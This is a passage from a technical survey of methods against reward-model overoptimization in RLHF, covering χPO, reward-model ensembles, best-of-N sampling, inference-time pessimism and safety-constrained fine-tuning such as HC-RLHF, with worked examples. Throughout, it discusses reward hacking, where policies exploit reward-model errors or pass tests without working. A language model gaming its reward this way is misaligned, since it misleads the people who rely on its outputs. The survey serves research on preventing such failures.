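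The experiment tested χPO on summarizing online posts, using a language model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summaries to a baseline's, averaged over three training runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
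| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings, in the first row, the difference is too small to matter. χPO's advantage appears when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker. Since χPO applies a stronger penalty at the same β, part of the advantage comes from staying closer to the reference policy. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to a bad choice of settings, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

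### Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

Both penalties measure distance from the reference policy, and neither depends on how sure the reward model is about a particular response. An alternative is to correct the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution over each response's reward. They imagine an adversary who may replace this distribution with a worse one, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The worst case is an effective reward of

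−β log E[exp(−r / β)],

which takes the place of r̂ in the objective. If the uncertainty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the effective reward is

μ − σ² / (2β).

Suppose the reward model in the example gave a standard deviation of 4β for its estimate of the rare response. The correction would subtract 8β from the estimate, leaving 6β, and the response's probability under the new policy would be 0.04% instead of 55%.

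In practice, the distribution often comes from an ensemble of reward models. Three common rules for combining their scores follow from the formula. The effective reward is the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β approaches zero. The third rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, is exact when the uncertainty is normally distributed. Developers usually tune this multiple by trial and error, but the formula sets it to 1/(2β).

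Suppose eight members of an ensemble give a response a score of 2 and two give it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −2.20 |

For a small β, the variance rule gives a value far below the lowest score of any ensemble member, which no distribution over these scores could justify. For β = 1, the rule is too lenient because the scores are skewed. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default for small ensembles, which provide too little information to estimate anything beyond the variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members.

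The paper contains no experiments. For simplicity, it uses the same β for the policy penalty and the adversary, but a developer could make the adversary stronger or weaker without changing how far the policy may move.

### Errors that every ensemble member shares

Hahami and colleagues summarise two earlier sets of tests. Coste and colleagues, who introduced the three rules for language models, found that the cautious rules reduced exploitation of reward-model errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, in reinforcement learning and in choosing the best of several sampled responses, but the reward models in an ensemble sometimes shared errors. Taking the lowest score could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike.

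Like ensembles of cost critics, ensembles of reward models cannot correct an error that all their members share. If all ten reward models overestimate the rare response by 14β, the policy again gives it 55% of the time. Models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share errors about responses that those comparisons do not cover. For example, they may all overrate long responses. This may explain why an ensemble raised true reward only slightly in the language-model test by Liu, Sun and Zheng. A distance penalty at least discourages moves toward unfamiliar responses, whether or not the reward models' scores for them differ.

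Training the members on different data can make them less alike. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate parts and train one DPO policy on each. Leaving aside a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, their method, PEPO, gives each response its lowest probability under any of these policies, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If three policies give response A probabilities of 60%, 90% and 70%, and give B the rest, the lowest values are 60% for A and 10% for B. After rescaling, PEPO produces A about 86% of the time and B about 14%.

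There are too many possible responses to add up these minimum probabilities, so PEPO draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the others. In the example, it would accept 70% of draws. Generation is slower when the members assign different probabilities to the same responses.

Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for PEPO that, like χPO's, depends on the coverage of a single good policy. Their proof applies only to problems with finitely many prompts and responses. Unlike χPO, PEPO can be used without knowing which policy produced the data, which is useful because developers often train on responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot see. PEPO improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also did well with one of 34 billion. Training the ensemble's members on separate data makes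 their chance errors less likely to coincide, but a bias shared by all the human judges would still affect every member.

### Worst-case regret

Guarding against the worst possible reward can be too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead guard against the worst possible regret, which is the gap in performance between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same true reward.

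Suppose a reward model estimates rewards of 1 and 0 for two responses, and an adversary chooses the true rewards, which may differ from the estimates by up to 2 in total. A policy that maximises its worst-case reward ignores the ranking and gives each response half the time, because the adversary would lower the reward of whichever response it favoured. A policy that minimises its worst-case regret uses the ranking but hedges, giving the first response 75% of the time. Its regret is then 0.75 whether the adversary adds 2 to the first reward or to the second. If it always gave the first response, its regret could reach 1.

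In training, the correction is a bonus added to the estimated reward. Wang and colleagues compared the peak gold reward of several methods on new prompts. PPO peaked at 1.20, GRPO at 1.27 and the regret method at 1.43, while the method that maximises worst-case reward reached only 0.79. The last result shows that pessimism can reduce reward more than the errors it prevents. These figures assume that training stops at the peak, but a developer without a gold model would not know when a policy had reached it, so they do not show what a developer would actually obtain.

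### Training without a KL penalty

The regret method has no explicit KL penalty, although it uses the KL divergence to decide how large an error in the reward to guard against. Some developers also drop the penalty when a rule checks the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on a program. The argument is that, unlike a reward model, a rule does not become less accurate when the policy moves away from old data, so a penalty would mostly hold back improvement. Limits on each update can still be useful, because they guard against errors in the surrogate objective rather than in the reward.

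Dropping the penalty also removes its other benefit, which is to preserve the policy's variety. Korbak and colleagues' argument for this benefit applies to any reward, including a perfect one. A rule can also be incomplete, like the vacuum cleaner's reward, if a program can pass all its tests without working properly. A KL penalty might limit how often the policy writes such programs, but only if the reference policy rarely wrote them.

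## Picking the best of many sampled answers

A developer can also use a reward model without fine-tuning the chatbot. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. No weights change, so N is the only setting that controls how hard the method optimises. Best-of-N also works with a model the developer can only query, although every answer takes N times as much computation to generate.

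### How far N draws can move the policy

Best-of-N can return a response only if at least one of the N draws produced it, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as under the reference policy. The usual formula for the KL divergence from the reference policy is

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which gives 1.4 for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If the reference policy has just two equally likely responses, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are unlikely to include the same response twice, as with most long answers.

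In that case the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. It is about 5 for 10 draws, 50 for 100 and 500 for 1,000, and grows much faster than the KL divergence. Under the bound behind χPO, the reward model's average error on the returned responses can therefore be up to 22 times its root-mean-square error on ordinary ones with 1,000 draws.

### A rare mistake with a high score

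Suppose 30% of the reference policy's answers to a mathematics problem are correct. The reward model scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, except that one answer in 1,000 is wrong but scores 2. Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if it draws at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which has probability 0.999^N − 0.699^N.

| Draws | Correct answers returned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
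| 4 | 76% |
| 16 | 98% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 8,192 | 0.03% |

The reward model's average error is 0.002 on ordinary responses but 1.26, or 632 times as large, on the answer chosen from 1,000 samples. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

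### A lower bound for every method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method could do if it can only draw responses from the reference policy and look up their scores and probabilities. The answer depends on the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary responses, ε², and on the coverage coefficient C of a good policy used for comparison. For any method and any C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a problem on which the method's true reward falls short of the good policy's by at least

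¼ × √(C × ε²).

If C is 100 and ε² is 0.01, this loss is at least 0.25.

Suppose the reference policy has 100 equally likely responses, one with a true reward of 1 and the rest with 0, and the reward model gives all of them 0. The reward model's mean squared error is 0.01, and a policy that always gives the good response has a coverage coefficient of 100. Because the scores are all the same, a method that has to work whichever response is good will find it only 1% of the time. Drawing more responses does not help. A more accurate reward model does, but cutting the mean squared error to a quarter only halves the bound.

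### Choosing the number of draws

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N loses at most about

C/N + √(N × ε²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term covers the risk of not drawing a good enough response. The second covers the reward model's errors, which matter more as N grows. With C = 20 and ε² = 0.0001, the sum is 0.47 for 50 draws and 0.24 for 250. It then rises to 0.34 for 1,000 draws and 1.00 for 10,000, at which point it guarantees nothing.

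Because N serves two purposes, even the best N is a compromise. At that N, the upper bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound shrinks in proportion to ε. A better proof would not close this gap, because for every N there are problems on which best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3) or more.

The guarantee for best-of-N improves when the good policy's largest probability ratio is small, not just its average ratio. If no response is more than 20 times as likely under the good policy as under the reference policy, the first term becomes exp(−N/20), which falls much faster than 20/N. In the same example, 92 draws would then reduce the sum to 0.11. With a suitable N, best-of-N matches the lower bound to within a logarithmic factor if the largest ratio replaces the average in that bound.

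The average and largest ratios are equal when answers are simply right or wrong. If 5% of the reference policy's answers are correct, a policy that gives only correct answers makes each one 20 times as likely, so both ratios are 20. The two ratios can differ greatly when quality varies by degree and the good policy strongly favours a few rare, excellent responses.

### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, inference-time pessimism, in which N sets the amount of computation and a separate setting, β, sets the caution. Without any training, it approximates the best policy under a χ² penalty, the kind used in χPO. The steps are as follows.

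1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) equals β.
3. Give each response the weight max(0, score − λ)/β, so that the weights average 1.
4. Draw responses again and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, which is (highest possible score − λ)/β. Return the first one accepted.

For example, suppose four responses score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the highest possible score is 1, and β is 0.1. The threshold is 0.6, because the last two responses exceed it by 0.1 and 0.3, which makes the average excess over all four equal to β. Dividing each excess by β gives weights of 1 and 3, and a response with the highest possible score would have a weight of 4. The method accepts the last two responses with probabilities of 25% and 75%, and always rejects the other two. If these four scores are typical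 of the reference policy, the method returns a response scoring 0.9 three quarters of the time, whereas best-of-4 on these responses would always return the one scoring 0.9.

The largest possible weight also limits how much more likely any response can become. This limit depends on β but not on N, so more draws only make the threshold more accurate and make it more likely that a response is accepted. In the mathematics example, with β = 0.1 and plenty of draws, the threshold settles at 0.67. Each correct answer becomes 3.3 times as likely and each overrated one 13 times as likely. The method returns a correct answer 98.7% of the time, whether it has a thousand draws or a million. On average, it needs about 13 draws to accept an answer.

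The choice of β still matters. In the same example, accuracy is 90% with β = 0.01, and with β = 0.001 the method always returns the overrated answer. With β = 0.5 it is too cautious and accuracy is 72%. The general guarantee is a loss of at most about

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β,

again ignoring constants. When β equals ε/√C, all three terms are equal and the loss matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. This guarantee is a floor, so quality can still fall as N grows if it starts out above the floor, but it cannot fall below it.

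A similar procedure for the KL penalty would need far more draws, because its weights grow exponentially with the score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the largest weight can be about e^10, or 22,000, compared with at most 11 under the χ² penalty.

### Tests on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), and college mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU). They used several small language models to generate about 20,000 responses to each question, then repeatedly sampled from these. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single response, in per cent, when each method could use up to 8,192 draws. The reward models are ordered from smallest to largest, left to right.

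| Language model and task | Method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | Pessimism | +0.9 | +5.6 | +12.0 | +12.4 |
| | Best-of-N | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Pessimism | +4.2 | +25.4 | +57.3 | +53.2 |
| | Best-of-N | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | Pessimism | +10.3 | +46.2 | +129.6 | +91.4 |
| | Best-of-N | −20.1 | +47.5 | +133.1 | +102.1 |

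With OASST, pessimism did better than best-of-N in 10 of the 11 combinations of language model and task, and tied in the other. With ArmoRM, best-of-N did better in 7 of the 11. Many of the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best β for each case but a fixed, very large N. When they also tuned N, the two methods performed about equally well. They attribute this to the tasks having right and wrong answers, since theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal for such tasks. A small test on open-ended questions was too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

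More draws do not always make best-of-N less accurate. On one GSM8K question the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct answer. With enough draws, best-of-N would always answer that question correctly, and any caution could only reduce accuracy.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend best-of-N more strongly. They read the experiments in the 2025 paper, which Block also worked on, as mostly favouring best-of-N with a tuned N, which either gave better answers or needed fewer draws. They also argue that average reward is the wrong measure when people only compare pairs of responses. They instead use the win rate, which is how often a judge would prefer the method's response to one from the reference policy, and they measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks a pair wrongly.

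By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and inference-time pessimism can do arbitrarily worse than a method designed for win rates. Pessimism, like the KL penalty, depends on the scale of the scores, whereas best-of-N uses only their ranking. Drawing too many samples still lowers the win rate, so Sriraman and Block add a penalty on any probability above a set multiple of the reference policy's, which provably prevents the decline.

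### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Inference-time pessimism treats two responses with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other is bizarre. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and lower the scores of individual responses instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A response with a large prediction error is probably unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a multiple of that error from its score.

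On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. Choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model's score peaked at 81.3% and fell to 80.3%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding unusual responses.

On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with ordinary best-of-N, from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalised score, and from 22.9% to 22.1% with familiarity alone. The researchers had trained the small network only on GSM8K, so the penalty also helped on unfamiliar tasks, but at the strength they used, it did not fully offset the badly wrong reward model.

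### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N also draws N responses, but picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/T). The temperature T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. As T approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. When T is very large, it picks almost uniformly among the N responses, which is nearly the same as sampling once from the reference policy.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, as the number of draws N grows, the method approaches the best policy under a KL penalty whose strength is set by the temperature T. The bound on the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but a lower temperature requires many more draws. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound falls below 0.01 after about 140 draws with T = 0.5 and about 550,000 with T = 0.1.

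With many draws, soft best-of-N therefore has the same weakness as the KL penalty. In the mathematics example, the best temperature is about 0.3, which gives 85% accuracy with unlimited draws. At a temperature of 0.1, the method returns the overrated answer 99% of the time.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, worked out when smoothing should help. Their bound on the loss of ordinary best-of-N depends on the reward model's largest error on any response. The bound for soft best-of-N replaces this with an average that gives extra weight to large errors, but adds a term for the loss from sometimes choosing lower-scoring responses. This term is T × log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of giving one of the best responses. If p is 1% and T is 0.1, the term is 0.46 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. With a perfect reward model,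 smoothing adds this term to the bound without any benefit.

One experiment used prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and had a language model judge the results. With a weak reward model, quality fell when N was large, and smoothing reduced the fall. Pessimism also helped most when the reward model was weak.

### Setting the caution without the true reward

All these methods have a setting whose best value depends on how wrong the reward model is. To use the formula β = ε/√C, a developer needs the reward model's error ε, which they can estimate from labelled responses, and the coverage C of a good policy, which is usually unknown. Huang and colleagues found that a fairly wide range of β reduced the decline, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning.

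*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the level of caution separately for each prompt, using only the reward model's scores. It estimates how the scores are distributed near the maximum. If very high scores are rare, it behaves more like soft best-of-N, and if many responses score close to the maximum, it moves toward the more cautious weights of inference-time pessimism. On several kinds of task, it did better than methods with a fixed level of caution.

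However, the scores alone are not enough to choose the right setting. If the one response in 1,000 that scored 2 in the mathematics example really were twice as good as an ordinary correct answer, drawing thousands of responses would be the right choice. But the scores would be the same, so a rule that uses only the scores would have to choose the same setting in both cases.

Khalaf and colleagues use outside evidence instead. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses that have both a reward-model score and a true score, perhaps from people or a stronger but more expensive model, and calculates the N or the temperature at which the average true score stops rising. In a simulation where the reward model misjudged only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with about 50 or more draws.

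HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as the number of draws, N, grows. The paper states this for any bounded reward, which is too general. Suppose one response in 100,000 in the mathematics example is both correct and scored 3. Accuracy then peaks at 98% with 16 draws, falls to about 6% with 5,000 and climbs back to 99% with 500,000. The theorem needs a further condition, such as true quality changing direction at most once as the score rises.

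The choice of which responses to label also matters. In the original example, a random sample of 100 responses has a 10% chance of including an overrated one. If the developer instead ran best-of-N 100 times with 1,000 draws each and labelled the winner of each run, about 63 of the 100 winners would be overrated.

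## Fine-tuning under a harmfulness limit with a held-out test

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a single reward model has to balance helpfulness against harm whenever a user asks for something dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. It then fine-tunes the language model to maximise average reward while keeping the average predicted cost below a threshold. A successor published in 2025 also tests the finished model on prompts held back from training, and returns it only if it passes.

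### Separate models for helpfulness and harm

For Safe RLHF, people first labelled each response as safe or harmful, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The cost model learns from the harm rankings which of two responses is more harmful. The labels set its zero point, so that a positive cost means a harmful response.

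Dai and colleagues originally aimed for every response to have a harmfulness score of zero or less. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they limited the average score instead and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, in three rounds, adding prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round on. According to human labellers, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

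### Why a policy can exceed the limit on new prompts

If the limit is active, the multiplier settles where the estimated average cost equals the threshold. Even if the estimate is unbiased, the true average exceeds the threshold about half the time. The estimate may also be too low, because the policy can learn responses that happen to score well on its training prompts.

Choosing among several versions of a policy adds the optimizer's curse. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) combined DPO with a multiplier and trained a new version in each of 15 rounds. They estimated each version's average cost from four responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, then returned the highest-reward version that met the limit of 0.

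On 2,000 new prompts, the chosen version narrowly met the limit, with an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70 across responses. With one response to each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 16.70 / √1,000 = 0.53, almost as large as the distance to the limit. A version with a true average of 0.3 would then wrongly appear to meet the limit 28% of the time. With ten such versions and independent errors, at least one would appear to meet it 97% of the time. Taking four responses per prompt would at best halve the standard error.

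### Training a candidate and testing it once

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduced HC-RLHF to control this error. The developer chooses a cost threshold τ and an acceptable failure probability δ, such as 10%.

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Use the training set to find a candidate policy with a high reward and a small KL divergence from the reference policy, subject to a tightened limit: average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ.
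3. Have the candidate respond to the m prompts in the safety set, and score the responses with the cost model.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost, U = sample mean + t × sample standard deviation / √m, where t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 10% and a large m.
5. Return the candidate if U ≤ τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", in which case the developer can keep the existing model.

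HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a policy with a true average cost above τ is at most δ. It can return such a policy only if the upper bound U is below the policy's true average cost, which happens with probability at most δ if the bound is valid.

Suppose the version of C-DPO (Liu, Zheng and Sun's method) with an average cost of −0.58 also had a sample mean of −0.58 and a sample standard deviation of 16.70 in the safety test, with τ = 0 and δ = 10%.

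| Prompts tested | Standard error | Upper bound U | Outcome | Chance of passing if the true average is −0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.10 | No Solution Found | 43% |
| 4,000 | 0.26 | −0.24 | Policy returned | 82% |

A policy with a true average of exactly 0 would pass 10% of the time at either sample size. More test data makes the method less likely to reject a good policy without changing the permitted error rate.

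The bound assumes independent prompts and a normally distributed sample mean. Normality is usually a reasonable assumption with thousands of prompts, but it can fail if a few extreme costs dominate the average. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require normality because it uses the range of possible costs instead. If costs ran from −50 to 50, the margin for 4,000 prompts would be 1.70 instead of 0.34, and the policy in the example would fail.

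### Why the method also tightens the training limit

The guarantee applies to the whole procedure and does not mean that a returned policy is safe with 90% probability. If training produced only candidates slightly over the threshold, about 10% would pass the test and every policy returned would be unsafe. The method therefore needs good candidates as well as a valid test.

The multiplier K in the tightened limit is

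K = 4 × t_B / √B + 2 × t_m / √m,

where B is the number of samples in a training batch and t_B and t_m are the t values for the two sample sizes. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With B = 100 and m = 4,000, K is about 0.56. For a standard deviation of 16.70, training would aim for an average cost of −9.3, although an average of −0.34 would be enough to pass the test. Most of this extra caution comes from the small batch. A policy can also satisfy the tightened limit by making its costs less variable, so it does not necessarily have to lower the average that far.

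### Violations and helpfulness in the experiments

The experiments used three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned them to follow instructions, then trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harm. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF used the same reward and cost models.

The main test of the guarantee was 30 training runs of the smallest model, each on 1,000 resampled prompts, with τ = 0 and δ = 10%. No run returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur only 4% of the time. But every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment does not show how well the test catches unsafe policies. The low failure rate came from the candidates themselves, probably because of the tightened training limit.

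A second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, with one run at each threshold.

| Cost threshold | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Broken | Broken |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

The comparison uses single runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The published pseudocode compares the upper bound with 0 without subtracting the threshold, which would make the safety test too lenient for negative thresholds. The results in the table come from a separate, larger set of prompts, so they do not depend on that test.

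The researchers found no loss of helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated HC-RLHF's response as more helpful in 55% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B and Safe RLHF's in 30%, with ties in the rest. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The gain in helpfulness is surprising because tightening a limit cannot raise the highest reward a policy could achieve within it. HC-RLHF's training may have worked better, in which case we can learn little from the comparison about how much the extra caution reduces helpfulness.

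### Testing several candidates

The safety set removes selection error when it is used to test only one candidate. Training fixes that candidate before anyone scores its responses to the safety set's prompts, so chance errors in the safety set cannot have influenced the choice.

This protection weakens if a developer tests several candidates and returns any that passes. If ten candidates are exactly at the limit and their errors are independent, at least one would pass 65% of the time. The same problem arises if the developer retrains and retests after a failure. Using new prompts for each attempt does not solve it, because each unsafe candidate still has up to a 10% chance of passing.

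One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates, much as Thind and colleagues did when they certified 40 engineering margins. For ten candidates, each test would use δ = 1%, and the margin with 4,000 prompts would grow from 0.34 to 0.61, so the policy with an average of −0.58 would fail. It is usually better to choose one candidate using the training set and test only that one.

### Harm that an average conceals

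Because the limit applies to the average cost, very safe responses can offset dangerous ones. The policy in the C-DPO example passes the test with 4,000 prompts, but if its costs were normally distributed, 49% of its responses would have a positive cost, which counts as harmful under the cost model. One published sample response from this version explains how to smuggle goods across a border.

A further difficulty in HC-RLHF is that its cost model learns only from rankings, not safety labels, so the training data doesn't establish 0 as the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the rankings equally well. A developer would have to look at labelled responses to check what a given threshold means.

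*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem with averages. Its method, RAD, compares the whole distribution of a policy's costs with that of the reference policy, and can give more weight to the worst responses. The version that considered only the worst responses produced 97% safe responses according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but its rewards were lower. Two other versions were less safe than Safe RLHF by the same measure. One that weighted all responses equally reached 92%, and one that focused on a single percentile reached 88%. RAD has no held-out test, so it offers no guarantee like HC-RLHF's.

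### Harm that the cost model misses

Even a perfect statistical test of the cost model's scores does not show whether those scores are right. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) asked human experts to review a Safe RLHF policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. They compared the experts' verdicts with the outputs of Safe RLHF's cost model and of their own cost model, which they had trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe.

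| Cost model | Responses classed as safe | Safe according to experts | Harmful according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

Safe RLHF's cost model flagged at least 628 safe responses as unsafe. In one example, it flagged a refusal, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". These errors are hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported for classifying responses as safe or harmful, although the two studies used different prompts and labelling rules.

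Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the rankings. When two safe responses are compared, training raises the harmfulness score of the slightly worse one, and six responses to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six safety labels. Their own model had far fewer false alarms but did not reduce the more dangerous kind of error. The experts judged about 9% of the responses that each model classed as safe to be harmful.

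Testing on held-out prompts cannot correct errors in the cost model, because the same model scores the responses in training and in the safety test. If the cost model underestimates the harm in some style of answer, training can make that style more common, and the policy will look as safe on new prompts as it did in training, however many new prompts are used.

Two judges gave very different results for a related method, LARA. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used best-of-N sampling and subtracted a multiple of predicted cost from each response's reward. Raising this multiple from zero made the responses much less harmful according to a separate cost model, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini was mostly rating overall quality, since its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness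 had a correlation of 0.73. That is plausible, but actual harm may also have fallen less than predicted cost did.

### Correcting the test with human labels

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a test that allows for an imperfect judge. People label a small set of responses, which gives estimates of how often the judge flags harmful responses and how often it flags harmless ones. The test uses these estimates to adjust the threshold for a much larger set labelled only by the judge, and adds a margin for uncertainty in the estimates.

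Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. If 2% of responses are harmful, it will flag 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7% of all responses. Certifying a harm rate below 2% therefore requires the flagged share to be below 6.7% by a sufficient margin. The human labels used to estimate the judge's error rates should come from responses by the policy under test. If training has taught that policy to produce harm that the judge misses, error rates measured on an older policy's responses will be too low.

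Human labels don't protect against a change in the prompts. HC-RLHF's guarantee depends on users sending prompts like those in the safety set, but people who want harmful answers will look for wording that gets them. When Pandit and colleagues tried 120 new prompts designed to get around safety training, their cost model classed 98 of Safe RLHF's responses as unsafe, compared with 14 from a policy trained with their own method.

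HC-RLHF also does not test the policies used during training, which matters when people have to see those policies' responses to judge them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that keeps every policy used during training within the harm limits. The method uses people's judgements of whether responses are harmless to estimate how far the policy is from each limit. It then uses a low estimate of that distance to decide how strongly to push the policy away from the limit.

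## Testing machine settings at the edge of a known safe set

An engineer tuning a drone's controller has to try each new setting in flight, and a bad one can cause a crash. Safe Bayesian optimisation methods start from settings known to be safe and move outward one test at a time. They choose some tests mainly to find out how far the safe region extends. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also gathers data near its cost limit, but only as a side effect of maximising reward.

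### An estimate and an uncertainty at every setting

Let g(x) be the safety margin at setting x, such as how far a motor's temperature is below its limit. A setting is safe if g(x) ≥ 0. The engineer can measure g at a few settings and must predict it at the others. A Gaussian process does this by treating the values of g at all settings as jointly normally distributed. Its kernel specifies how strongly the values at two settings are correlated, and this correlation usually weakens as the settings move apart.

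Suppose that before any test, g has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every setting, and that two settings at a distance d have a correlation of ρ = exp(−d²/2). The engineer measures a margin of 1.5 at setting 0, with negligible noise. At a distance d from there, the model predicts

estimate = 1.5ρ, with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²).

Near the tested setting, the estimate is close to 1.5 and the uncertainty is small. Far away, both return to their original values.

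### One step outward

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, admits a setting only if a pessimistic bound on its margin meets the constraint. In the version that uses the Gaussian process alone, the condition is

estimate − β × standard deviation ≥ 0,

where β sets the level of caution. Among the admitted settings, SafeOpt considers those that might perform best and those that might enlarge the safe set if the result were good. It tests the most uncertain of these.

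With β = 2, the safe set in the example ends at setting 0.67, where the estimated margin is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6. SafeOpt tests that setting next. Suppose the measured margin is 1.2, as predicted.

| Setting | Estimate | Standard deviation after one test | Pessimistic bound | Standard deviation after two tests | Pessimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 1.21 |
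| 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.68 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.87 | −1.02 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
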